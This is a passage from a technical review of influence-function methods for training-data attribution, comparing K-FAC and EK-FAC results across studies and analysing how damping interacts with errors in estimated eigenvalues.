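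This seems to conflict with *Better Hessians Matter*, where K-FAC's eigenvalues caused a substantial part of the lost LDS, but the two studies measured different things. LDS measures how well influence scores predict retraining, while Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked sentences had a target property. Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn the grammar of "the boy hurt himself". A more accurate method might rank such sentences higher and score worse on this test. Word matching found sentences with words like "himself" perfectly, while influence functions found at most 30%, but this gap reflects the task more than how well either method predicts retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained with only one random seed and rescaled all gradients to the same length, which removes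 some of the information in an ordinary influence score.

Retraining tests on GPT-2 are more favourable to EK-FAC. When Heo and colleagues calculated the LDS, EK-FAC performed best among the tested methods that can handle models with billions of parameters, including K-FAC and plain products of gradients.

They also compared 28 versions of the scores, most calculated from compressed gradients. Versions that agreed more closely with EK-FAC generally had a higher LDS. The Spearman correlation between agreement and LDS was 0.95 when agreement meant finding the same top 20 examples and 0.84 when it meant matching the whole ranking. This is good evidence that EK-FAC is a useful reference for testing compression, but weaker evidence about curvature, because the versions differed mostly in how much of the gradient they kept.

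In one test on OLMo 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues modified two existing compression methods to correct for curvature with EK-FAC before compressing the gradients. This treats curvature more faithfully, but the modified versions generally agreed less well with full EK-FAC scores than the originals, which estimate curvature after compression. A curvature estimate that is accurate for full gradients may not suit compressed ones.

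### Damping and errors in the eigenvalues

Damping may explain why eigenvalue correction matters more in some experiments than in others. Suppose every estimated eigenvalue is ten times too small. The next table shows how many times too large the multiplier $1/(\lambda+\delta)$ becomes:

| True eigenvalue | Estimate | No damping | Damping 0.01 | Damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
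| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

With damping of 0.1, the error in the smallest eigenvalue almost disappears, but the error in the largest is nearly unchanged. For a user who needs heavy damping, it is therefore mostly the accuracy of the large eigenvalues that matters. This fits LoRIF's result, which came close to the full calculation without estimating most of the small eigenvalues.

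The experiments offer some support for this. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Wang and colleagues found that ASTRA's advantage over the ordinary solver was notably larger with damping of 0.0001 than with 0.0052. With light damping, more of the score comes from the flat directions, where the ordinary solver is slowest. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, raising the damping from 0.01 to 0.1 improved K-FAC's result by 0.9 points and EK-FAC's by 0.7, more than the eigenvalue correction did at either setting. But two damping values and a measure other than the LDS are not enough to find the best damping strength.

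None of these four studies varied the damping and reported how the LDS changed. Wang and colleagues avoided tuning it by calculating it from the learning rate and the number of training steps, as SOURCE does. The values ranged from 0.0009 for a small regression network to 0.1 for a network trained briefly on partly mislabelled images. Heo and colleagues set the damping for each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue, which adjusts for differences in scale between layers. Either rule may be reasonable, but the studies do not compare them.

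*Better Hessians Matter* used no damping, so it may overstate how much a more accurate Hessian improves attribution in ordinary use. The study proposes repeating the experiment with damping from 0.00000001 to 0.1 and cut-offs from 0.00000001 to 0.01. If the five matrices had nearly the same LDS, each at its best damping, K-FAC would be good enough for networks like these. If the exact Hessian still had a clearly higher LDS, the extra computation would be easier to justify.
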